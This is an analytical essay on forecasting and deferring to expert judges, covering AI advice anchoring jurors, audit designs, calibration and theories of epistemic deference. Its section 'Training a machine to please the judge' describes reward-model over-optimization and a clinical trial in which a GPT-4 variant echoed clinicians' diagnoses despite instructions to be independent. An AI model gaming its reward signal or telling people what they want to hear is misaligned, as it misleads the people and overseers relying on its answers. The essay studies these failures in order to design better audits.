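Deep Funding's jurors saw an AI model's advice before they decided. For each pair of projects, the Verdict tool displayed the model's choice, its estimate of how many times more valuable that project was, and a short explanation. Niemerg writes in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that this was meant as a "calibration anchor", one informed view that jurors could use or reject. The model's choices came mostly from an existing set of project weights that Niemerg expected to be reasonably close to the jurors' own evaluations, so jurors in effect saw a forecast of their verdict.

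A juror who ignored the recommendation would still have been exposed to the same weights in other ways. The program that wrote the project summaries received each project's rank, along with examples of how strongly to describe projects at different ranks. Jurors also picked projects to compare from a list sorted by estimated value, and one juror noticed that projects at the top got more attention.

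The forecasts probably had the most influence on the software dependencies, where the tool filled in every weight for a project's maintainers to correct. They typically changed perhaps four to seven entries in a list of up to 70. Maintainers corrected real mistakes, such as too low a weight for software that mattered to upcoming work the AI had no information about. But unchanged entries are weak evidence that the maintainers agreed with them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

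Those weights were also meant to set the starting prices for the market in dependencies. If maintainers leave most of the weights unchanged, the starting prices will look like excellent forecasts even if the weights are poor.

Jurors' later agreement with the AI therefore proves very little. In the earlier trial, without recommendations, two jurors chose the same project about 60% of the time, which is the rate you would expect if votes split 72 to 28. Suppose half of the new jurors simply accept the AI's choice, the rest vote as before, and the AI always picks the more popular project. That project's share of the vote would rise to 86%, and two jurors would agree 76% of the time. Better summaries could produce the same increase by helping jurors understand the projects. To tell these explanations apart, Niemerg would need some jurors who never saw the recommendations.

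### Should a good verdict surprise anyone?

Gooen has argued that the judge needn't add much to what the forecasters already know. In *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*, he imagines forecasters who post what they learn and a judge who reads all of it before deciding. If the forecasts are calibrated, they reflect what this evidence justifies. The judge could investigate further, but the forecasters should expect the score to stay the same on average, just as Van Nostrand's distributions had to average out to her current view. For the forecasters, the extra research only makes their payments depend more on luck.

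Gooen concludes that the judge should mainly check that the forecasts are calibrated and sensibly combined. To do this, the judge needs roughly the information the forecasters had, but no more. If he is right, Samantha's audits could be far shorter than the 40 hours he suggested in 2018.

The argument depends on calibration, which Gooen acknowledges can't be taken for granted. He also expects forecasters to share much of their information because it will generally support their side. The judge would then be reading arguments from people with money at stake. If they are all on the same side, she may need to do her own research to find arguments for the other side.

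A lazy judge could also satisfy Gooen's condition perfectly by copying the average forecast, and so could a judge whom the forecasters had persuaded to share their views. In both cases, the verdicts wouldn't surprise the forecasters, and their record would look excellent.

The size of the individual surprises can help expose copying. A judge who does her own research should often surprise the forecasters, even if the surprises average zero. Suppose the forecasters expect Samantha's scores to differ from their average forecasts with a standard deviation of 1.0. Over ten audits, the squared differences should average about 1. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, an average of 0.1 or less would happen by chance less than once in 5,000 rounds. An average that low would suggest that either she is copying or the forecasters have greatly overstated their uncertainty.

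But this check won't work for long. After a few rounds, forecasters will learn that her conclusions stay close to their forecasts, and they will narrow their distributions. Their small errors will then match their stated uncertainty, as they would if she judged carefully and the forecasters understood her very well.

### Hiding the forecasts at random

An organizer can measure the influence by hiding the forecasts from the judge, Samantha, on a random half of the audited cases. Let d be the difference between the forecast and the verdict she would reach alone. If seeing the forecast moves her verdict a fraction w of the way toward it, the difference shrinks to (1 − w) × d. If her verdicts typically differ from the forecasts by 1.0 point when she can't see them and by 0.6 when she can, w is about 0.4.

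An influence of that size would weaken the correction that audits are supposed to provide. If the forecasts are 0.4 too high on average, and Samantha moves 40% of the way toward them, the audits will show an error of only 0.24. An organizer could avoid this by basing the correction only on audits where Samantha couldn't see the forecasts.

Ten audits in each half are too few to measure w reliably, because chance could easily produce a difference as large as the one between 1.0 and 0.6. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, the organizer would need about 30 audits in each half, or six rounds at ten audits a round.

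A smaller difference may also mean that the forecasters' research was useful. To separate research from anchoring, the organizer could randomly assign each paper to one of three conditions: Samantha sees nothing, the evidence with opinions removed, or the evidence and the forecasts. Comparing the last two would show how much the opinions and numbers add. To test for persuasion, the organizer could limit comments on some papers to researchers paid a flat fee, who gain nothing from a particular verdict. These comparisons don't show whether the influence makes her more accurate, so some of the questions need known answers. The Foretold organizers considered repeating their trial on such questions without showing the judge any comments.

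Testing the effect of forecasts on a single judge creates another difficulty. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, discuss an experiment in Wisconsin in which one judge saw a computer's risk scores for defendants in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones. The design assumes that seeing a score in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in the next. But people like to be consistent, so a judge who sees scores only half the time might ignore them, or might learn what tends to produce a high score and apply that to the other cases. Either would make decisions in the two groups more alike, and the experiment would understate the effect of showing scores in every case.

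Raji and Liu suggest a design from economics that randomizes at two levels, so that different judges see the scores in different proportions of their cases. An organizer who depends on Samantha alone can't use this design because it requires several judges. Hiding the forecasts for whole rounds at a time would help a little, but she would still remember what she learned from earlier rounds.

### Training a machine to please the judge

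The pressure is much stronger when a machine produces the work being judged and learns from the results. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, people compare or rate a model's answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict those ratings. Training then changes the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings, whereas Samantha's forecasters can only comment on papers. Christiano's imaginary program Arthur similarly takes whichever action it expects Hugh to rate most highly.

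The model may learn to produce answers that fool the reward model but wouldn't fool a person (over-optimization). It may also learn to tell people what they want to hear (sycophancy). More accurate predictions of the rater would fix over-optimization but not sycophancy.

Over-optimization can begin with a rare error. Suppose a person would rate a system's answers at 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and a reward model predicts each rating with an error of 0.5. But one answer in 1,000 has a quirk, such as confident jargon, that makes the reward model predict a 10 when the person would give it a 3. The system generates several answers and shows the person the one with the highest predicted rating.

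| Answers generated | Average predicted rating of the chosen answer | Average rating by the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 4.8 |

Choosing from more answers helps at first. But with 1,000, the system has a 63% chance of finding one of the bad ones, and the person is less satisfied than with a single answer even though the predicted rating keeps rising. Checking 100 ordinary answers at random would miss the problem 90% of the time, while checking ten of the answers the system chose from sets of 1,000 would typically turn up about six bad ones. When a system optimizes against predicted verdicts, the organizer therefore has to audit its final output and repeat the audits as training continues.

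Audits help less against sycophancy, because the judge may sincerely approve of the flattering answer. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a likely example from a trial with 70 clinicians. Some clinicians consulted a customized version of GPT-4 from the start. Others first wrote their own three most likely diagnoses and pasted them in with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyze each case independently before considering the clinician's view.

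The model apparently did not form its diagnoses independently. Everett and colleagues compared them with clinicians' initial diagnoses in 29 cases where the model had seen the clinician's answer and 29 where it hadn't. The model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, against 3% when it hadn't. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The researchers connect this to earlier findings on sycophancy and to training that rewards answers people like. Some of the overlap could be legitimate, since a physician's opinion is evidence about the patient. But the model was supposed to set that evidence aside, and a clinician looking for a second opinion would have received something closer to a repetition of their own.

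The clinicians didn't seem to mind. In the group that answered first, 95% said the tool was a valuable collaborator, and 97% said its recommendations made them more confident in their diagnoses. Using those ratings to train the next version would reward it for echoing clinicians' answers as well as for giving useful advice.

The only countermeasure that acted on the model itself was an instruction to be independent, and it failed. Withholding the clinician's answer from the model worked much better, but the clinician may then anchor on the model's answer. Clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 85% overall, against 82% for those who answered first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnoses and next steps, so the usual advice to decide before looking may make those decisions worse. An organizer who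 wants two independent opinions can have the judge and the model each record an answer before either sees the other's. That would keep the forecasts from influencing the verdict used to score them, and the judge could still use the model's answer when deciding what to do.

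## Does predicting an expert teach calibration or deference?

Even if Samantha never sees the forecasts, the forecasters will spend round after round learning to predict her. This could make them better judges of research, or only better at guessing her opinion. Which happens depends on how her verdicts relate to the facts and to what the forecasters already know.

The comparison is easiest with a question that has a true answer. Suppose Samantha gives the probability that a paper's main result would hold up in a large new study, rather than scoring the paper from 1 to 10.

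### When predicting the expert and predicting the truth are the same task

A forecaster who has read a paper thinks its result has a 60% chance of holding up. Samantha will read it too, and will also rerun the analysis. The forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that she reproduces the published numbers, which would make the result 75% likely to hold up. If she fails to reproduce them, it is only 25% likely. Her verdict will be 75% or 25%, and the forecaster's expectation of it is

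0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 25% = 60%

This equals the forecaster's own probability, as it must. Let Y be 1 if the result would hold up and 0 if it wouldn't. Let F be everything the forecaster knows, and G everything Samantha will know when she decides. If her verdict V is the correct probability given G, and G includes all of F, then

E[V | F] = E[ E[Y | G] | F ] = E[Y | F]

Here E[Y | F] is the average of Y given F, which is the forecaster's probability that the result would hold up. The last step is the law of iterated expectations. The forecaster can't expect a better-informed verdict to be higher on average than their own probability, because any reason to expect that would already be a reason to raise that probability.

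If the organizer scores forecasts by their squared distance from the verdict, the best forecast is the expected verdict given F, E[V | F]. A forecaster who cares only about matching Samantha should then report exactly what they believe about the result.

Her verdicts would even be better feedback than the facts. For any forecast s,

E[(s − Y)²] = E[(s − V)²] + E[V(1 − V)]

The last term is the uncertainty that remains after Samantha's check, and no forecast can change it. In the example, a forecast of 60% has an expected penalty of 0.24 when scored against the facts but only 0.0525 when scored against the verdict, and the difference of 0.1875 is due to luck. Because scores against the verdict contain less luck, it takes fewer of them to identify good forecasters. Suppose one forecaster says 60% for every paper like this one and another says 70%. It would take 384 new studies for the better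 forecaster's average lead to reach twice its standard error, but only 84 of Samantha's verdicts.

### What goes wrong when the conditions fail

Now suppose that results of a certain kind hold up 60% of the time, and Samantha gives all of them 80%.

| Forecast | Penalty against Samantha's verdicts | Expected penalty against the facts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.28 |

A forecaster who learns to say 80% scores perfectly against Samantha and loses 0.04 against the facts. In general, the loss from predicting the expert instead of the truth is the square of the bias that the forecaster can foresee:

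loss = (E[V | F] − E[Y | F])²

An expert's errors don't bias forecasts of her judgment if forecasters can't predict them. If Samantha were 20 points too high on half of these papers and 20 points too low on the rest, and forecasters couldn't tell which were which, the best prediction of her verdict would still be 60%. Goldberg's models were more accurate than his clinicians for the same reason. Forecasters copy only the errors they can predict, and those are the ones they would be best able to correct.

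Some forecasters still improve by learning to predict a biased expert. Someone who starts out saying 95% for these papers has an expected penalty of 0.36 when scored against the facts, and learning to say 80% lowers it to 0.28. Forecasters get worse if their own beliefs were closer to the truth than Samantha's.

The two targets can also differ because people start from different assumptions. Suppose Samantha and a forecaster both see a pilot study whose result is four times as likely if the paper's claim is true as if it is false. Samantha started at 50%, so her odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. The forecaster thinks only a fifth of such claims are true, so their odds go from 1:4 to 1:1, or 50%. Neither has reasoned badly, and a forecaster who knows where Samantha started will predict that she says 80% while believing 50% themselves. Good records of how often such claims turn out to be true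 would show who had the better starting point, but organizers who need to forecast an expert often don't have them.

Finally, the forecaster may know something the expert doesn't. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2006) imagines a weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 5%, unaware that Elga has been secretly seeding the clouds. He should predict that she will say 5%, even though he should think rain is much more likely than that. If he told her about the seeding, she would raise her estimate to match his. This is a good reason to let a judge read the forecasters' evidence, even though they could also use it to influence her.

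### Testing an expert by predicting changes of mind

The same law applies to one person's beliefs over time, which is why Van Nostrand's distributions had to average out to her current view. Bas van Fraassen made this into a principle he called Reflection. As Elga explains it, your current probability of rain, given that you will put it at 25% tomorrow, should be 25%.

The principle has exceptions. Bob may expect to be drunk at midnight and convinced he can drive perfectly well, but he shouldn't adopt that opinion now. Joe remembers having sushi for breakfast, and can stay sure of it even if he expects to forget it within a year. But 40 hours with a paper shouldn't impair Samantha's judgment or make her forget much, so Reflection should roughly apply to her.

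Outsiders can use this to test her. Suppose they correctly predict that the claims she puts at 60% after a first reading will average 70% in her final verdicts. At most one of those averages can match the share of the claims that are true. If study usually brings her closer to the truth, her first readings were miscalibrated, and she would do better to use the outsiders' forecast of her verdict until she has time to study a claim.

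The test can't show which of the two averages was wrong. In the San Juan example, the fact-checker who finds the same false story in two newspapers also changes their view in a direction that others can foresee. The forecasters may also have read something that Samantha will find only later. Her 60% could then be a sensible response to what she had seen.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test that needs no forecasters, only a record of someone's changing probabilities. They measure movement by adding up the squares of the changes. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For someone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. The proof for a single change from p to p′ uses only the fact that p′ must average p:

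expected movement = E[(p′ − p)²] = E[p′²] − p²

expected reduction = p(1 − p) − E[p′(1 − p′)] = E[p′²] − p²

In their example, a person watches two coin tosses, starting with a 25% chance of seeing two heads. The uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875, and is always zero after both tosses.

| Tosses | Probability of two heads | Movement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, then heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 | 1/4 |
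| Heads, then tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 | 1/4 |
| Tails, then either | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 | 1/2 |

The average movement is also 0.1875.

By contrast, if Samantha goes from 70% to 40% and back to 70%, her movement is 0.18 and her uncertainty hasn't changed. This could happen to anyone once, but if it keeps happening, she is probably overreacting to whatever she read last. Augenblick and Rabin examined more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than reduction in uncertainty. People who moved a lot on one event tended to do so on others, so an organizer might be able to compare candidate judges this way.

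However, a judge can pass the test and still be badly calibrated. A judge who always moves from 50% to 75% passes, even though the change is predictable, and so does one who assigns 80% to everything and never revises it.

The strength of the evidence may help forecasters guess which way an expert will move. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If Samantha learns that a large replication failed and lowers her estimate only from 70% to 40%, forecasters might reasonably expect her to end up lower. Predicting her final verdict would then correct for her slow reaction, provided she does eventually lower her estimate further.

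### How much should anyone defer to an expert?

Haim Gaifman proposed a simple definition in 1988, which Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, uses as a starting point. You treat someone as an expert if just learning their probability for a claim would make you adopt it:

P(H | the expert's probability for H is x) = x

A forecaster who treats Samantha this way and is sure that she will say 80% should already believe 80%.

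Elga points out that this kind of deference combines trust that the expert has all the information you have with trust in how she reasons from it. If a meteorologist has all the data but is drunk, you can trust her information but not her reasoning. If she reasons well but doesn't know about the cloud seeding, you should believe what she would believe if you told her. Elga thinks that complete deference of either kind is rarely right, because if a good forecaster becomes confident that it will rain eggplants tomorrow, it is sensible to conclude that she has gone crazy.

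If forecasters distrust Samantha's verdict because they have seen evidence she hasn't, the organizer can show it to her, which should bring her verdict closer to their beliefs. But if they think she reasons badly from the same evidence, showing her more evidence may not help.

Roussos notes that deferring to a miscalibrated expert means treating them as if they were calibrated. He thinks this can still be sensible, because laypeople usually don't know which way the expert is wrong and would do worse on their own. Someone who does know can treat the verdict as evidence instead, and apply Bayes' rule. Suppose half of all results hold up, and Samantha says "80%" for 30% of those that do and for 20% of those that don't. When she says 80%, the probability is really

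(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 60%

Roussos objects that this method demands too much of real people, who would need an opinion in advance about every report any expert might give on any question. The method is more realistic for one judge with a long record, but only if somebody eventually finds out which of the papers she judged held up.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski goes further than Gaifman. In her view, as *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) describes it, an authority's opinion should replace your own reasons. You still have them, but you stop weighing them. For example, a driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light without weighing the risk of a ticket against being late.

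The main argument for this view comes from Joseph Raz and concerns track records. Suppose an expert is right more often than you are, and you follow the expert except when your own opinion seems strong enough to outweigh theirs. You do as well as the expert when you follow them and no better than before when you don't, so you would have been better off always following. Zagzebski adds evidence from experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time, while people choose green on about 75% of the trials and are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

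Raz assumes that you have no other relevant information, but forecasters often have some. Suppose Samantha is right about 80% of results and you are right about 60%, with independent errors. When you disagree, she is right 73% of the time, so Raz's advice is good. But suppose you occasionally discover that a paper's data can't be genuine, and on those papers you are right 95% of the time. If she disagrees with you about one of them, she is right only 17% of the time, so following her would make you less accurate.

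Lackey's objections concern people who trust the wrong authority. Someone raised among white supremacists may sincerely judge that the group's teachings are a better guide than their own thinking, and Zagzebski's account would then make it rational to believe those teachings. Similarly, a churchgoer might have good reason to trust a pastor on moral questions, and the pastor might then say that women are morally inferior to men. The churchgoer has plenty of evidence against this, but on Zagzebski's account is supposed to have stopped weighing it. Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisers. *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* extends her criticism to experts who exploit trust.

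Defenders of Zagzebski's approach have tried to limit this problem. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, reports Thomas Grundmann's argument that laypeople can always use reasons from outside the expert's field to decide whether the person still deserves authority. For instance, they might notice that other experts disagree or that the expert has contradicted themselves. Hexsel defends a narrower version, in which disagreeing with an authority is rational only in a limited range of cases, and argues that it doesn't leave people defenseless against predatory experts.

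These replies may be enough for a patient deciding whether to believe a doctor. They are less convincing for forecasters, who spend hours on the evidence and may be the only people able to notice that the judge is wrong. If forecasters stop weighing their own reasons, the organizer may never learn of the judge's mistakes.

### Trusting an expert without copying them

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) look for a weaker kind of deference that still takes experts seriously. They start from a technical problem with rules like Gaifman's. A sensible expert may be unsure that her own opinion is the one to follow. If you learn that it is, you can't also adopt her doubt about it, so you can't adopt all of her opinions.

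In their account, you defer to an expert if you would rather let the expert's probabilities make any decision for you than use your own. They prove this is the same as expecting the expert to be more accurate than you on every reasonable measure. You can also defer on only some questions. For example, most people would let a weather forecaster decide whether they carry an umbrella but not whether they throw out last weekend's bananas.

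This kind of deference doesn't require your probability to match your expectation of the expert's. Suppose you give a claim a 50% chance and consider two possible advisers:

| | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Your expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good adviser | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Anti-expert | 20% | 80% | 50% |

You believe 50% and expect the good adviser to say 55% on average, but you should still let her decide, because she will be closer to the truth than you are whatever the answer is. The anti-expert always leans the wrong way, even though your expectation of his verdict exactly matches your own belief.

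By the law of iterated expectations, if a judge is well informed and unbiased, forecasters' own beliefs will match their average predictions of the judge's conclusion, but a match doesn't show that the judge is any good. An organizer who asks forecasters for both numbers and finds no difference has learned only that they don't expect the judge to be too high or too low on average.

The LessWrong post *Local Trust* describes a forecaster, Alice, who is somewhat overconfident. When she says 75%, your best estimate is 70%, but you would still let her decide for you. For example, suppose she says 25% half the time, 75% a quarter of the time and 90% a quarter of the time, and the events happen in 25%, 70% and 95% of those cases. Before hearing from her, you think an event has a 54% chance. Someone offers you a 72-cent ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. On your own you would refuse. Alice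 would buy the ticket when she is at 75%, losing two cents on average, and also at 90%, gaining 23 cents on average. Letting her decide earns you about five cents per offer, so you can trust her with the decision even though you think the chance is 70% when she says 75%.

Someone can predict a view accurately without holding it. Lackey describes a creationist teacher whose faith prevents her from believing that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, but who reliably teaches it to her students. She could presumably predict a biologist's verdicts very well too. Her record would show that she understands what biologists think, but it wouldn't show whether she agrees with them.

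### What different kinds of feedback teach

It is less clear whether people still separate their own judgment from their prediction of the expert's after hundreds of rounds in which only the prediction earns money. A formula fitted to an expert's judgments does not separate the expert's errors from the truth. Goldberg's models of his psychologists predicted the diagnoses less well than a formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves, because the ratings alone could not show that a psychologist was weighting the test scores badly.

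People bring their own knowledge to the task, so they might do better. Karger and colleagues compared prizes for matching superforecasters with prizes for matching outcomes, but participants made only one set of forecasts, so the experiment didn't test what people learn from repeated feedback. Forecasters in the Foretold trial could learn from two pilot rounds, but nobody checked the forecasters' own beliefs against the facts before and after. Neither study shows whether practice at predicting an expert makes people better or worse calibrated about the world.

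A fairly simple experiment could test this directly. Researchers could train one group on an expert's verdicts and another on the true answers to the same questions, then ask both groups for their own beliefs about new questions with known answers. The expert should have a known bias, such as rating one type of claim 20 points too high. The first group has learned to defer if its own beliefs drift toward that bias, but not if the bias appears only in its predictions of the expert.

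Some of the new questions should come from other subjects, to test whether the training transfers. A habit of avoiding extreme probabilities without strong evidence might be useful in any subject, but knowing that Samantha overrates famous universities is useful only for predicting Samantha or judges like her. Augenblick and Rabin's results suggest that people carry at least some habits from question to question. This makes transfer plausible, but it could also mean that bad habits are hard to train away.

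Computer simulations suggest that deference can be worth learning. *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust* (Douven and Kriegeskorte, 2026) used a large set of human probability judgments to simulate communities whose members gradually gave more weight to peers who outperformed them. The members learned whom to trust without being told in advance who the experts were, and they learned faster when they shared information about reputations. The benefit depends on how the community measures performance. If forecasters see only Samantha's verdicts, the peers who seem to outperform them will be those who predict her best, and learning from those peers would spread her biases.

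Still, a forecaster can learn more from an imperfect expert's verdicts than from the same number of true answers, even when that number is fairly large. Suppose a forecaster wants to learn how often a certain kind of result holds up, and the true rate is 60%. Averaging n true answers gives an expected squared error of 0.24/n. Averaging n of Samantha's verdicts gives b² + v/n, where b is her bias and v is the variance of her verdicts. If v is 0.04, her verdicts give a smaller expected error until n reaches 0.20/b².

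| Samantha's bias | Number of cases at which true answers become the better guide |
|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 500 |
| 5 percentage points | 80 |
| 10 percentage points | 20 |
| 20 percentage points | 5 |

With ten audits a round, a five-point bias would take eight rounds to outweigh the advantage of less noisy feedback. True answers may also take years to arrive, or never arrive. So it seems likely that predicting a good expert mostly teaches beginners calibration, and that copying her biases mainly harms experienced forecasters who could have noticed them.

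### Asking for beliefs as well as predictions

The most direct remedy is to ask forecasters both what the judge will conclude and what they themselves believe. The Foretold organizers suggested this for future experiments. They would give more weight to people who predict Van Nostrand accurately and still disagree with her, since such people may know something she doesn't. The "surprisingly popular" method similarly uses the difference between what people answer and what they expect others to answer.

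Lackey's creationist teacher would accurately predict what biologists conclude, disagree with them, and be wrong. A large gap between forecasters' predictions and their own beliefs is therefore a reason to look again at a paper, but not to side with the forecasters.

The organizer also needs to give people a reason to answer the second question carefully. Audits reward only the prediction, so someone in a hurry can enter the same number twice. Still, asking takes very little effort, and it lets forecasters say so when they think the judge is wrong, without hurting their scores.

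Another remedy is to include questions with factual answers. This doesn't work well if forecasters give only one number. Suppose the facts will settle a share m of the questions, Samantha will settle the rest, and nobody can tell in advance which is which. Under a squared-error score, the best forecast is

(1 − m) × E[V | F] + m × E[Y | F]

If Samantha will say 80% and the truth is 60%, then the best forecast is 78% with m at 10%. With m at 50% it is 70%, which is neither a good prediction of her verdict nor what the forecaster believes about the facts. If forecasters can tell which questions will be scored against the facts, they will predict the facts on those and Samantha's verdict on the rest, so the factual questions won't discourage deference on the others.

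Factual questions are much more useful when forecasters also give the second answer. The organizer can score predictions of the judge's conclusions on the audited papers, and score beliefs on whichever papers somebody later tries to replicate. As long as each paper might be replicated, forecasters have a reason to report honest beliefs about all of them. Unfortunately, they can often guess which questions will never have a factual answer, such as whether a grant was worth the money.

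Factual questions can also reveal the judge's own bias, if she gives her verdicts before anyone knows the answers. Suppose Samantha gives each of 100 results an 80% chance of holding up, and only 60 do. The standard error is about five percentage points, so a gap of 20 is very unlikely to be luck. The organizer can then treat her 80% as 60% on similar questions. With only ten results, the standard error would be about 15 points, and the same gap could easily be luck. The correction may also be wrong for questions whose answers can't be checked.

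### Using several judges, or making the judge a forecaster

Adding a second judge helps if the judges' biases differ. Suppose results hold up 60% of the time, Samantha gives them 80% and the second judge gives them 50%. If forecasters know that each judge is equally likely to do the audit, their best prediction is 65%. The squared difference between their prediction and the true rate falls from 0.04 to 0.0025. The judges' disagreement about the same papers also shows that at least one of them is miscalibrated.

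If both judges say 80%, forecasters will keep predicting 80%, and nothing will look wrong. Hiding the names of Deep Funding's jurors has the same limitation. The organizer therefore wants judges with different training and social circles, but such judges may disagree so much that people can't agree on which of them are competent. Lackey quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who observes that experts are easiest to identify when there is an independent check on who is getting things right. A few factual questions could provide that check.

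An organizer can also score judges on how well they predict themselves. After four hours with a paper, Samantha would give a probability distribution for what she will think after 40, and the organizer would score it against her 40-hour conclusion on the papers drawn for audit. Van Nostrand's verdicts already took this form, and the Foretold organizers suggested using such predictions to score judges. The scores would probably have been useful feedback for Van Nostrand, since her three-minute estimates predicted her own conclusions poorly.

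A judge can get a perfect score by never changing her mind. To prevent this, someone else could do the 40 hours of study, much as Hanson wants later historians to re-examine earlier historians' rankings. Samantha would then have no reason to be stubborn, but she would be forecasting another expert's verdict, so she would have a reason to copy any of that expert's biases she could foresee.
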